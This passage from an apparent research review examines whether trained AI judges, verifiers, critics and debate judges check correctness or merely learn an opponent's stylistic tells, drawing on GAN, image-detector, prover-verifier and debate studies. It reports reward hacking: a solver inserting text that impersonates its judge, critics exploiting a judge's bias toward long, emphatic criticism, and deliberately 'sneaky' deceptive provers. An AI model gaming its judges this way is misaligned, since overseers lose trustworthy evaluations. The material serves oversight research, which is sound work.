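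Nothing in the training objective tells a discriminator what to do with such an image. A sample $x$ contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log(1 - D(x))$$

to the sum that the discriminator maximises. If neither the data nor the generator ever produces $x$, both probabilities are zero and the contribution is zero whatever $D(x)$ is. The verdict then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from the samples it did see.

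Even a perfect discriminator can go wrong on samples that are merely very rare. Suppose the real data are numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fakes follow the same curve with mean 2. The formula for the best discriminator becomes

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2x - 2}}$$

The discriminator gives 0, a typical real value, a score of 0.88. It gives −5 a score of 0.99999, although fewer than one in a million real values are that low. Such values are even rarer among the fakes, and the discriminator only compares the two sources. To reject −5, it would have to measure distance from the real data, a change Olsson and colleagues suggest for future tournaments.

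A new deceiver's solutions may not resemble those the verifier saw from either the helpful or the sneaky role in training. This doesn't matter if the verifier has learned to check the work, but if it has learned to compare styles, it might reject correct solutions as readily as it accepts wrong ones.

### Detectors trained on one image generator

Image detectors, which classify a picture as real or generated, have been tested on many more generators. Researchers train these detectors once on a fixed collection of images, and the generators don't adapt to them, so they are not co-trained. Like discriminators, they learn from labels that record where an image came from, so the same limit applies to what they can show about judges of correctness.

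Early studies found that a detector trained on one GAN performed poorly on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained an ordinary image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by 20 copies of a GAN called ProGAN, each trained on a different category of object. They then tested the classifier on images from ProGAN and ten other generators.

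Average precision measures how consistently the detector gives generated images higher "fake" scores than real ones. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. In one version of the experiment, each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG. The table gives the average precision for six of the unfamiliar generators.

| Test generator | Unaltered training images | With blur and JPEG compression |
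|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 95.4 |
| SAN (sharpens real photographs) | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces in real videos) | 98.2 | 66.3 |

The detector did extremely well on StyleGAN, whose structure is similar to ProGAN's, whether or not its training images were altered with blur and compression. Altering them greatly improved the results on GauGAN and greatly worsened them on SAN and DeepFake, so the average over all 11 generators rose only from 90.1 to 90.8. Blur and compression destroy fine detail, which probably made the detector rely on coarser traces. SAN adds only fine detail to a real photograph, which would explain why the detector trained on altered images struggled with it.

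Training on more varied images also helped. The average was 81.3 with ProGAN images from only two categories of object and 91.4 with images from 16. The generator's design was the same throughout, so a judge may generalise better after seeing one opponent's work on many subjects. *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021), a replication, repeated nearly all of the experiments.

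All 11 generators use layers of convolutions to enlarge a small array of numbers into a picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that this shared design leaves similar flaws in the pictures. If they are right, the detector had learned a tell of a whole family of generators, and it would keep working until someone built generators differently. OpenAI's sneaky-only attacks leave open whether the judge had likewise learned a tell of one model family, because all the provers came from the same family.

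Images that look partly real can also mislead a detector. *Stay-Positive* (2025) argues that a detector should ignore signs that an image is real and look only for signs that it is fake. Its modified detector gained 5.67 points of average precision on sharpened photographs, perhaps because the real parts of those pictures no longer counted as evidence that they were real. The paper also found that some patterns the detector associated with fakes occur in video game images that the test set counts as real, so the detector may mistake those images for fakes.

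### Newer generators

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) tried to prevent detectors from learning one generator's marks. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to turn each picture into a list of 768 numbers. CLIP was not trained to tell real images from fake ones, and the detector uses it unchanged. In the simplest version, the detector stores these lists for a set of real and generated images, then gives a new picture the label of the most similar stored image. This limits what the detector can learn, although the stored fakes still come from particular generators.

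Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since put both detectors through a much harder test in *AIGI-26*. They collected images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and matched them with real photographs of similar subjects. They tested the original detectors, retrained them on 5% of the new collection, and then tested the retrained versions on DailyBench, a separate collection. The table gives the percentage of each kind of image that each detector classified correctly.

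| Detector | Training images | Test images | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | original | AIGI-26 | 96.2 | 9.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | AIGI-26 | AIGI-26 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | AIGI-26 | DailyBench | 48.8 | 83.5 |
| CLIP-based | original | AIGI-26 | 54.8 | 50.9 |
| CLIP-based | AIGI-26 | AIGI-26 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| CLIP-based | AIGI-26 | DailyBench | 14.2 | 91.6 |

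The original detector from Wang and colleagues accepted about nine in ten of the new fakes as real. Three other detectors did worse, recognising at most 0.2% of the generated images. A judge behaves this way when it treats the absence of familiar marks as evidence that an image is genuine. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much, because average precision was also low, at 59.2 or less for all 15 original detectors.

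Retraining restored most of the accuracy on the same 26 generators, so the detectors' designs were not the main problem. On DailyBench, however, the errors reversed, and the retrained CLIP-based detector caught 91.6% of the fakes but called 86% of the real photographs fake. New generators can't explain the errors on real photographs. The detector had presumably learned what real images look like in one collection and rejected real images of other kinds.

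The pattern was similar but milder on Treasure-37, another outside collection. The retrained detector from Wang and colleagues correctly classified 56.0% of the real images and 80.0% of the generated ones. Ding and colleagues' own detector had the best overall accuracy on both outside collections, at 69.8% and 68.3%, down from 88.5% on AIGI-26.

Tells can also come from how researchers collect and store images rather than from the generator. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) notes that some detectors exploit the file format and struggle on a test set where all images, real and generated, are PNG files. Ding and colleagues converted all their images to JPEG to avoid this, though the conversion may also have erased some genuine traces that the older detectors relied on.

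*SciFigDetect* (2026), which tests detectors on scientific figures, reports the clearest failure to transfer from one generator to another. A detector called Effort, trained on figures from the generator Nano Banana, was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures but 28.40% accurate on GPT's. Training on several generators raised its average accuracy to 95.58%, but that test included only generators used in training.

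There is also recent evidence of strong transfer. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that its detector, FOX, had a mean AUC of 0.961 over 33 generators and 0.934 over the 14 newest. The developers chose the detector's final version using a collection released before any of those 14 appeared, so the collection can't have included their images. The release dates alone can't show that the training images also excluded them. AUC also measures only ranking, so a developer would still have to pick a cut-off for a new generator without seeing its images.

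A detector's success on ten unfamiliar generators in 2019 was a poor predictor of its success on generators built six years later. Similarly, testing a verifier on provers from the same family, or of the same age, could make it look more general than it is.

### Whether falsehood has a style of its own

An image detector only has to recognise every generator, whereas a judge of truth has to determine whether an answer is right, and recognising the language model that wrote it is little help with that. The judge could rely on style alone only if false statements shared a style.

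Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, had some success in finding human-written misinformation. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020), Schuster and colleagues argue that people write differently when they are trying to deceive, but that a language model writes in a consistent style whatever its user wants. They built two test sets, one for text completion and one for editing, in which people use the same kind of model for honest and dishonest purposes. Stylometry could identify text from a model but couldn't separate the false text from the legitimate text.

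This follows from the definition of a tell. If one model writes both the true and the false articles in the same style, the model's stylistic marks still identify the source $S$, but $S$ no longer predicts falsehood. A detector that learned those marks from a collection where every machine-written article was false would also reject the true ones.

The result concerns models that nobody had trained to deceive a particular judge. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded one model for answering correctly in one role and incorrectly in another, and under one of their reward schemes the two roles kept distinct styles. Training can therefore create a stylistic difference between true and false answers, but another deceiver may not show it.

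Even among people, the signs of deception seem to vary with the subject. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed the research and found that certain features of language indicated deception in particular collections of text, but not in texts about other subjects. They conclude that deception probably leaves no stylistic trace that is independent of content. For example, writers of fake hotel reviews might overuse superlatives because they have never seen the room, but looking for superlatives would not help detect a false alibi.

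Their conclusion is compatible with stylometry's success on human misinformation, since a stylistic feature can work well within one collection of texts and fail outside it. Both publications predate current language models. But if they are broadly right, there is no general style of lying for a judge to learn. A judge that does well by reading style has learned the style of the deceivers in its data, and it can reliably reject a new deceiver's false claims only by checking whether they are true.

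### From a generator's mistakes to other models' mistakes

Another way to test whether a judge relies on tells is to give it accidental mistakes by other models. In the earlier worked example, the judge rejected answers that contained a stock phrase. If an honest solver rarely used that phrase, the judge would accept about 98% of its mistakes. A judge that relies on a tell should therefore do badly on accidental mistakes, including ones it could have caught by checking.

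Three systems from 2025 have been tested this way, and all three improved. The tests change both the problems and the model that makes the mistakes, but none introduces a new deceiver, because the new models are attempting to answer correctly.

*RL Tango* (2025) has no deceiver in training either. It trains a generator to solve maths problems and a verifier to judge the solutions, alternating three generator updates with one verifier update. The generator earns reward for correct final answers and for steps that the verifier approves. The verifier writes a judgement of each step and then of the whole solution, and it earns reward when its overall judgement is right. It never receives labels for individual steps.

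Most early solutions were wrong, so this verifier quickly learned to call every solution wrong. The developers removed this shortcut by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or wrong, was rarer. A tell is harder to remove this way, because developers can count correct solutions but may not know which feature of the writing to balance.

On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, the verifier had an F1 score of 43.9. This score combines accuracy on correct and erroneous samples. An instruction-tuned model of the same size and family scored 32.6 without the verifier's training. The solutions did not come from the verifier's own generator, so the gain is evidence that its skill carries over to other writers. However, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the verifier, scored 52.7 with no special training.

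*RL Tango* also compared co-training with training a verifier against a frozen generator. The task was simple: joining the last letters of a list of words. The verifier trained with the frozen generator soon stopped improving, while the co-trained one kept improving. The paper concludes that a changing generator provides more varied reasoning to learn from. But it seems to have tested each verifier on new problems solved by the generator it had trained with. A verifier that had learned its generator's habits would also have done well on that test, so the ProcessBench result is stronger evidence.

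### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors create a greater risk of tells. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a reward model learns to spot steps that a generator has corrupted. Half of its training examples are correct steps from a standard set of worked solutions, and the other half are incorrect steps from current and past versions of the generator. The source of a step therefore perfectly predicts whether it is correct, so training never penalises the reward model for relying on source.

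A training rule limits how recognisable the generator can become by preventing it from developing its own style. Its version of a step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and its edits may change only a limited proportion of the text. Edits within these limits could still leave traces.

The test used the reward model to guide four other models, from 12 to 120 billion parameters, as they solved problems step by step. When the reward model rejected a step, the solver tried again. The solvers wrote their own steps, so a reward model that could only tell the worked solutions from the generator's output would have been of little use. The paper reports that solvers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the strongest earlier reward model, but an unweighted average of the scores in its main table gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

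The new reward model's gains over the earlier one were larger on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. On the test set closest to the training problems, it matched the earlier model with one solver and did slightly worse with the other three. On a set of olympiad problems, it did better by 3.7 to 6.4 points. On university science questions, it beat the earlier model with all four solvers, though the smallest solver scored higher with a method that used no trained judge (47.6% against 43.2%).

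In a further experiment, the researchers put more pressure on the reward model by training a 12-billion-parameter solver to earn high scores from it. The solver's accuracy on the familiar test set rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for a solver trained only on whether its final answers were right. If the reward model had relied on marks that were easy to fake, the solver could have learned to fake them, and its accuracy might have fallen as its scores rose. Of the tests of these three systems, this one comes closest to testing a judge against a new opponent, because training rewarded the solver for getting steps accepted. But it rewarded good steps as well as deceptive ones, and the solver was not told to be wrong.

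The reward model often failed to catch solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. In one case, it accepted a solver's use of a test for alternating series on a series whose terms did not alternate in sign one by one. The researchers suspect that their generator rarely produced errors of this type. This is a gap in training rather than reliance on a tell, but a new deceiver could exploit it just as well.

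### When a critic trains for longer against its own opponent

*SPC* gives more detail, reporting results separately for correct and incorrect steps and after each round of training. Its critic began as a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Before the critic met any deceiver, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 21,800 written critiques whose verdicts agreed with human labels. This gave it some practice in checking steps before there was a tell to learn, which may have protected it.

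The sneaky generator picks one of five types of error and rewrites a correct step to include it. To confirm that the new step is harmful, the researchers have another model finish the solution several times from each version. They keep the pair only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time after the original step and never after the rewritten one. The original solutions come from several model families, which adds variety to the correct steps, but every incorrect step in the game comes from the sneaky generator.

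On ProcessBench, the critic's average accuracy over correct and incorrect steps rose from 70.8% before the adversarial training to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. As in the tests of the other two systems, the writers and problems were new to the critic, but the errors were accidental.

The averages hide a difference between two other sets of human-labelled steps:

| Test set | Round | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
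|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | before | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| PRM800K | after two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench | before | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| DeltaBench | after two rounds | 68.2% | 52.8% |

The critic's first fine-tuning used PRM800K's training data, so the PRM800K test set was fairly familiar. On that set, the critic improved on both correct and incorrect steps. DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning from models such as R1 and QwQ, which look quite different from anything in the critic's training. On DeltaBench, the critic became much better at accepting correct steps but worse at catching incorrect ones.

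A critic that had partly learned the sneaky generator's marks would change in this direction, because it would let through more of R1's mistakes, which would lack those marks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the critic gained 22.3 points on correct steps and lost 11.2 on incorrect ones, so it became better at telling them apart. It may simply have stopped mistaking a long-winded style for error. But the share of incorrect steps it rejects fell, and that share would matter most to a developer who wanted the critic to stop falsehoods from an unfamiliar model.

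For the second round of training, the researchers first tried the natural next step of having the updated generator play against the updated critic, and added the results to the first round's data. Accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They reached 77.7% only by having the updated generator play against the original, weaker critic and training on those games instead.

They suggest that the critic overfitted because the game was too one-sided. The updated generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the original critic. If the critic had learned a tell, it would also beat its current opponent easily while getting worse at judging everyone else. A shortage of difficult examples would produce the same pattern, since a critic that wins nearly every game has few mistakes to learn from. Testing the 72.0% critic on planted errors from a different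 generator would help distinguish these explanations. If it had learned its opponent's tells, it should catch far fewer of the new generator's errors, even those of the same five types and of similar difficulty.

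## When the judge hears two opposing debaters

The critics and verifiers described so far had to find every error on their own. In a debate, a second model earns reward for exposing the first one's mistakes, so the judge has less need to rely on tells. But the judge sees a true and a false argument side by side, which makes small differences in style easier to notice.

### One model on both sides

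In most debate experiments, including Radhakrishnan's, one model writes both arguments, so the only possible tell is a difference in how it defends true and false answers.

Debate makes such a difference easier to use. Suppose every argument has a score for how insistent it sounds. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is higher by $d$ for false arguments. A judge that sees one argument, equally likely to be true or false, does best to reject it if its score is above the halfway point between the two averages. A judge that sees both sides does best to reject the more insistent one. If the two scores are independent, the judge is right with probability

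$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) \text{ with one argument}, \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \text{ with two}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For $d = 1$, that is 69% with one argument and 76% with two. The advantage could be larger in practice, because both arguments concern the same question. A topic that makes everyone sound insistent would mislead a judge that sees one argument, but it cancels out when the judge compares two.

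### Arguing for and against a model's own answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for differences of this kind on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four language models each question five times and treated the most frequent answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145 of 300. The models debated each other in pairs, defending each position in turn, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

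All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for opposite positions, without telling GPT-5 which position the model believed. It consistently rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

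A judge might therefore learn that an elaborate, combative argument is one the debater doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often makes their stories longer and more elaborate. They don't know how far this applies to language models, or whether the pattern will persist in more capable ones.

The judge's own opinions could also explain the finding about persuasiveness. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, which suggests that it favored some positions regardless of which models were debating. If it tended to share the debaters' beliefs, arguments for those beliefs would win more often even if they were no better. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the study couldn't measure whether the judge was right.

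Even a reliable sign of disbelief would only be a tell, because it predicts falsehood only as well as the debater's beliefs do. If the debater is right about 90% of questions, a judge that always detects disbelief is also right about 90% of them and repeats the debater's mistakes on the other 10%.

Irving and colleagues meant a different disadvantage when they proposed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false claim about a story may find no passage to support it, or may have to contradict a passage that its opponent can quote. Training can remove a combative tone if the judge penalises it, but it can't add a supporting passage to the story. This disadvantage would last, and it would affect an unfamiliar debater as much as a familiar one. Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters, so their results don't show which of the differences they found would last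 through training.

Kenton and colleagues saw some signs of deception disappear during training. In one experiment, they instructed their maths model to give wrong answers but still rewarded it for convincing a frozen judge. At first, the model made unexplained leaps and sometimes gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, its solutions were indistinguishable from those of a model without the instruction, because it had started solving the problems correctly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model could have learned to deceive without giving itself away.

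### What an honest opponent can add

In the earlier worked example, the judge's check flagged 80% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones. A flag had a likelihood ratio of 8, too low to outweigh the missing stock phrase, whose presence or absence changed the odds by a factor of 13.7. Suppose an opponent points to the faulty line, so that the check flags 95% of incorrect answers and 5% of correct ones. The ratio for a flag rises to 19, and the judge does best to follow the check in every case. It then accepts 5% of the new deceiver's false answers instead of 98%.

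This depends on the opponent being honest or the judge seeing through invented errors. If false accusations still get 10% of correct answers flagged, the ratio is only 9.5, and the judge again accepts flagged answers that lack the phrase.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much a critic helps an untrained judge. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved judging in three of five pairings of debater and judge, compared with hearing the first model alone. In those three, the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points.

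Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges also checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it. A judge that learns this habit in training would need some other way to decide whom to trust, and a tell would work well. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

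People can benefit from debate without having studied the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about science and technology. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn the model's habits beforehand. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results were mixed when language models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was small enough to be chance.

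### Debates with a trained judge

A judge can learn the debaters' habits during training. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge was trained alongside its debater. Radhakrishnan then tested it on arguments from several versions of that debater, saved at different points in training. Some versions wrote several arguments and submitted the one the judge found most convincing. The test therefore included weaker and stronger versions of the debater the judge had trained with, but no other debater.

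The comparison with a blind judge can't rule out tells either, because a tell would be in the arguments, which the blind judge never saw.

The judge had better evidence than style, because software marked every quotation that really occurred in the hidden passage, and the judge was told to trust only those. After training, it also did better when the stronger debater argued the wrong side. It may have learned to use the quotations better, or it may have learned a tell that strong and weak versions of the debater shared.

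Radhakrishnan suggested a more revealing later experiment. The developers would train a judge on several tasks, freeze it, and then train a debater on a new task. This debater probably wouldn't share weights with the earlier one.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested a trained judge on a new debater. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on people's verdicts on two collections of earlier debates, one with human debaters and one with GPT-4 debaters. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about short stories in front of this judge, which never trained on the new model's arguments. As the debater improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The judge can't have achieved this by learning the new debater's tells. However, the debater's training had begun with transcripts from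 the same two collections, so its style may have been partly familiar to the judge.

The study also trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. At first, the judge sided with them only 36% of the time, although they were right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this happened because the judge had trained on consultants that were people or GPT-4 Turbo. The new consultant may have been less skilled than those, or its writing may have looked unfamiliar. If the second explanation is right, the judge was rejecting arguments partly because of who wrote them.

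Win rates under the trained judge and under GPT-4o, an untrained judge, had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned to argue in ways that convince judges in general, while the consultants had learned more about what convinced the trained judge in particular. By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had at the start.

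Letting the debaters answer each other made little difference. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% when it read two consultants' arguments together. It was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Seeing evidence for both answers seems to have helped the judge more than having an opponent expose errors.

In the scam-video study, *Beyond Risk Cues*, one model plays both a prosecution that always argues "scam" and a defence that always argues "not a scam". The prompt never reveals which side is right, so the model has no separate instructions for deceiving, unlike the sneaky prover in OpenAI's experiment. This precaution could prevent some tells.

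The training data could still contain tells. GPT-5.5 could see the correct labels when it wrote the misleading arguments, and another model selected the ones most likely to mislead. The arguments for the correct labels came from the same debates and weren't selected for being convincing. A judge trained on this data could learn how GPT-5.5 writes when it is trying to mislead.

The table gives results for three judges based on the same model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Look-alikes are harmless videos with features common in scams. The last two columns give the share of initially correct verdicts that changed when the judge read a misleading argument, either on its own or as part of a full debate.

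| Judge | Accuracy | Look-alikes called scams | Misled by one argument | Misled in a full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.3% | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Trained without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Trained on debates | 93.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Training on debates made the judge much harder to mislead. But GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments in this test too, and also selected them. The judge may have learned either to weigh arguments against the video or to recognise GPT-5.5's attempts to mislead.

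The judge was still right 93.3% of the time without any arguments. Unlike the judges of hidden stories, it could see the video itself. But without arguments it mistook 6.1% of look-alikes for scams, compared with 4.4% when it had them.

The debater in the accuracy test was the same kind that produced the judge's training debates, but retrained on all the training videos. So this judge wasn't tested on an unfamiliar debater either.

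None of these three experiments isolates tell-reading in a co-trained judge. Radhakrishnan's judge trained alongside its debater but never faced a different one. The judge in Arnesen and colleagues' study did face a new debater, but it hadn't been trained alongside any debater.

### A frozen judge and a critic that keeps learning

Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the judge fixed. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. They compared this with training the solver against the judge without a critic.

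They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If a judge sees 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions and accepts 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the incorrect ones, its MCC is 0.61. If the solver then learns to get 60 incorrect solutions accepted instead of 30, its reward rises but the judge's MCC falls to 0.35.

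Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The solver started to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy then stayed near that peak, whereas it declined without a critic. This matters when developers have no correct answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

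Kenton and colleagues also checked for the kind of cycling that occurs in GANs. They paired solvers and critics from slightly different points in training and found no clear cycles. But they compared only versions that were close together, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

When the critic could write as much as it liked, its criticisms became very long and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though the critic still used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The limits may also have kept it from fully explaining subtle errors.

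Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic on easier maths problems with a weaker language model as the judge. The solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and did so more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that this solver could already do most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had limited how much it could reason. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the judge held up better in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

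### Whether to update the judge as well

Kenton and colleagues expect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in that source, unless something in the training prevents this. They prefer debate to updating the judge because in debate the model itself helps the judge. The same model acts as solver and critic, so as it gets better at solving, it should also get better at criticizing. In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn along with the solver were no better than having no critic. This supports the idea that the critic has to improve with the solver, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test an updated judge, so debate's advantage over that approach is still a prediction.

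Updating the judge could correct weaknesses that debate leaves in place. The frozen judge favoured long criticisms throughout training, so the critic needed a word limit. If the critic attacks correct and incorrect solutions with equal emphasis, a judge trained on the right answers would learn to ignore emphasis. Developers might then be able to relax the limit.

But the critic may be more emphatic when it has found no real error. The judge would then learn that emphasis is a sign of a correct solution. This is a tell, and if a different critic used capital letters to point out real errors, the judge would reject its criticism.

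Updating the judge also requires correct answers, which developers lack for the tasks where they most need a judge. Kenton and colleagues withheld the answers from their main training runs for this reason. Developers could train a judge on maths and then use it on tasks without known answers, but debaters may write differently on those tasks, and a tell learned on maths could fail.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that a frozen judge might miss a good deal. They used correct answers to train the critic in two ways, with solutions from a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

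This is a good argument for training the judge directly, but the critic that classified solutions was also a trained judge with a single opponent. It was validated on new problems with the same solver it had trained on, so it may have learned that solver's habits as well as some mathematics.

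## How to test whether a judge relies on style, and how to train it not to

Four tests can help show whether a judge, such as the critic Kenton and colleagues trained, has learned to check the work or only to recognise one opponent. They use answers whose correctness doesn't match the prover's role, rewritten answers, answers from opponents trained against other judges, and answers from a new deceiver trained from different starting weights.

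### Answers that don't match the role

The easiest test is to score the judge separately on role-aligned and role-misaligned answers. In the worked example, the judge that follows the tell is right about 98% of the role-aligned answers and 2% of the role-misaligned ones. Its overall accuracy of 93.2% hides this gap because only 5% of answers are misaligned.

The two kinds of misaligned answer need separate scores. The table compares three judges. One reads the tell, one uses only the check, and one rejects an answer if it contains the phrase or the check flags it.

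| Judge | Right on role-aligned answers | Incorrect helpful answers rejected | Correct sneaky answers accepted | False answers accepted from the new deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only | 98% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Check only | 85% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Rejects on either | 93.9% | 80.4% | 1.8% | 19.6% |

The last judge judges only 41% of misaligned answers correctly, but it resists the new deceiver as well as the check does. Most of the misaligned answers it misjudges are correct answers from the sneaky role. It would also unfairly penalize an honest writer who often uses the phrase.

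A judge may score low on incorrect helpful answers even if it doesn't rely on a tell, because the helpful prover probably makes most of its mistakes on the hardest problems, where any judge would struggle. Developers can check this by giving the same answers to a judge that has never trained on either role, such as the round 0 verifier of Kirchner and colleagues. If that judge does just as badly, difficulty is the more likely explanation. The score is also imprecise, because a test set of 2,000 answers contains only about 50 misaligned answers of each kind, which gives a score of 80% a standard error of nearly 6 points.

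The test can also work without roles. In Kirchner and colleagues' run without roles, early snapshots of the prover gave mostly correct answers and late ones gave mostly wrong answers, so the informative answers would be early mistakes and late correct solutions.

### Rewriting the answer

Another test is to change either the style or the correctness of an answer while keeping the other fixed. A judge that rejects answers because they contain a stock phrase will start to accept a false answer when developers remove the phrase but leave the error. It will still reject the answer if they fix the error but leave the phrase.

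*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports such an experiment on a frozen judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose only task was to recognise its own writing. The judge read answers from a much smaller Qwen model and gave the probability $p$ that it had written each one. The researchers took 100 correct answers in each of four subjects and used a fixed rule to make a wrong version of each with the smallest possible edit, such as replacing the final number in a maths solution or flipping one operator in a program. They also made copies of both versions with a comment-like line added at the start.

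If $y_0$ is the correct answer, $z_0$ the incorrect one, and $y_1$ and $z_1$ the same two with the extra line, the two effects are

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{1}\big(\log p(y_i) - \log p(z_i)\big)$$

$$\text{style} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \in \{y,z\}}\big|\log p(w_0) - \log p(w_1)\big|$$

For maths, the correctness effect was 2.51 and the style effect was 0.78, which means the error typically divided the probability by about 12, while the extra line changed it by a factor of about 2. Correctness had the larger effect in all four subjects.

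DeepSeek answered 96.3% of the maths test correctly and the small model 55.7%, so a correct answer was evidence that DeepSeek had written it. Training the small model to pass as DeepSeek even raised its maths accuracy to 68.8%. When correctness and source are correlated, a judge asked about one can end up tracking the other.

The researchers point out that the edit in maths changed only the final number, which then contradicted the working, so the judge may have reacted to the contradiction. They also note that adding one fixed line is a very limited change of style.

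A better test would plant an error inside the working. *LIFT* (2025) describes a way to do this. A model receives a false statement and, guided by 16 examples, rewrites it in the style of the step it will replace. One example turns a plain multiplication into a commented line of code.

Developers also need to confirm that a rewrite changed only what they intended. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini added or removed a chosen feature in answers from 50 pairs. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini then scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it had made that change and left the rest alone. The second scorer was a useful safeguard because GPT-5-mini was scoring its own rewrites.

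If an answer is paraphrased and judged again, a changed verdict is more informative than an unchanged one. A judge that still rejects a false answer may have found the error, or it may have recognised tells that survived the paraphrase, as some did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The paraphrasing model may also add tells of its own, so developers should use the same model to paraphrase correct and incorrect answers.

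### Every judge against every opponent

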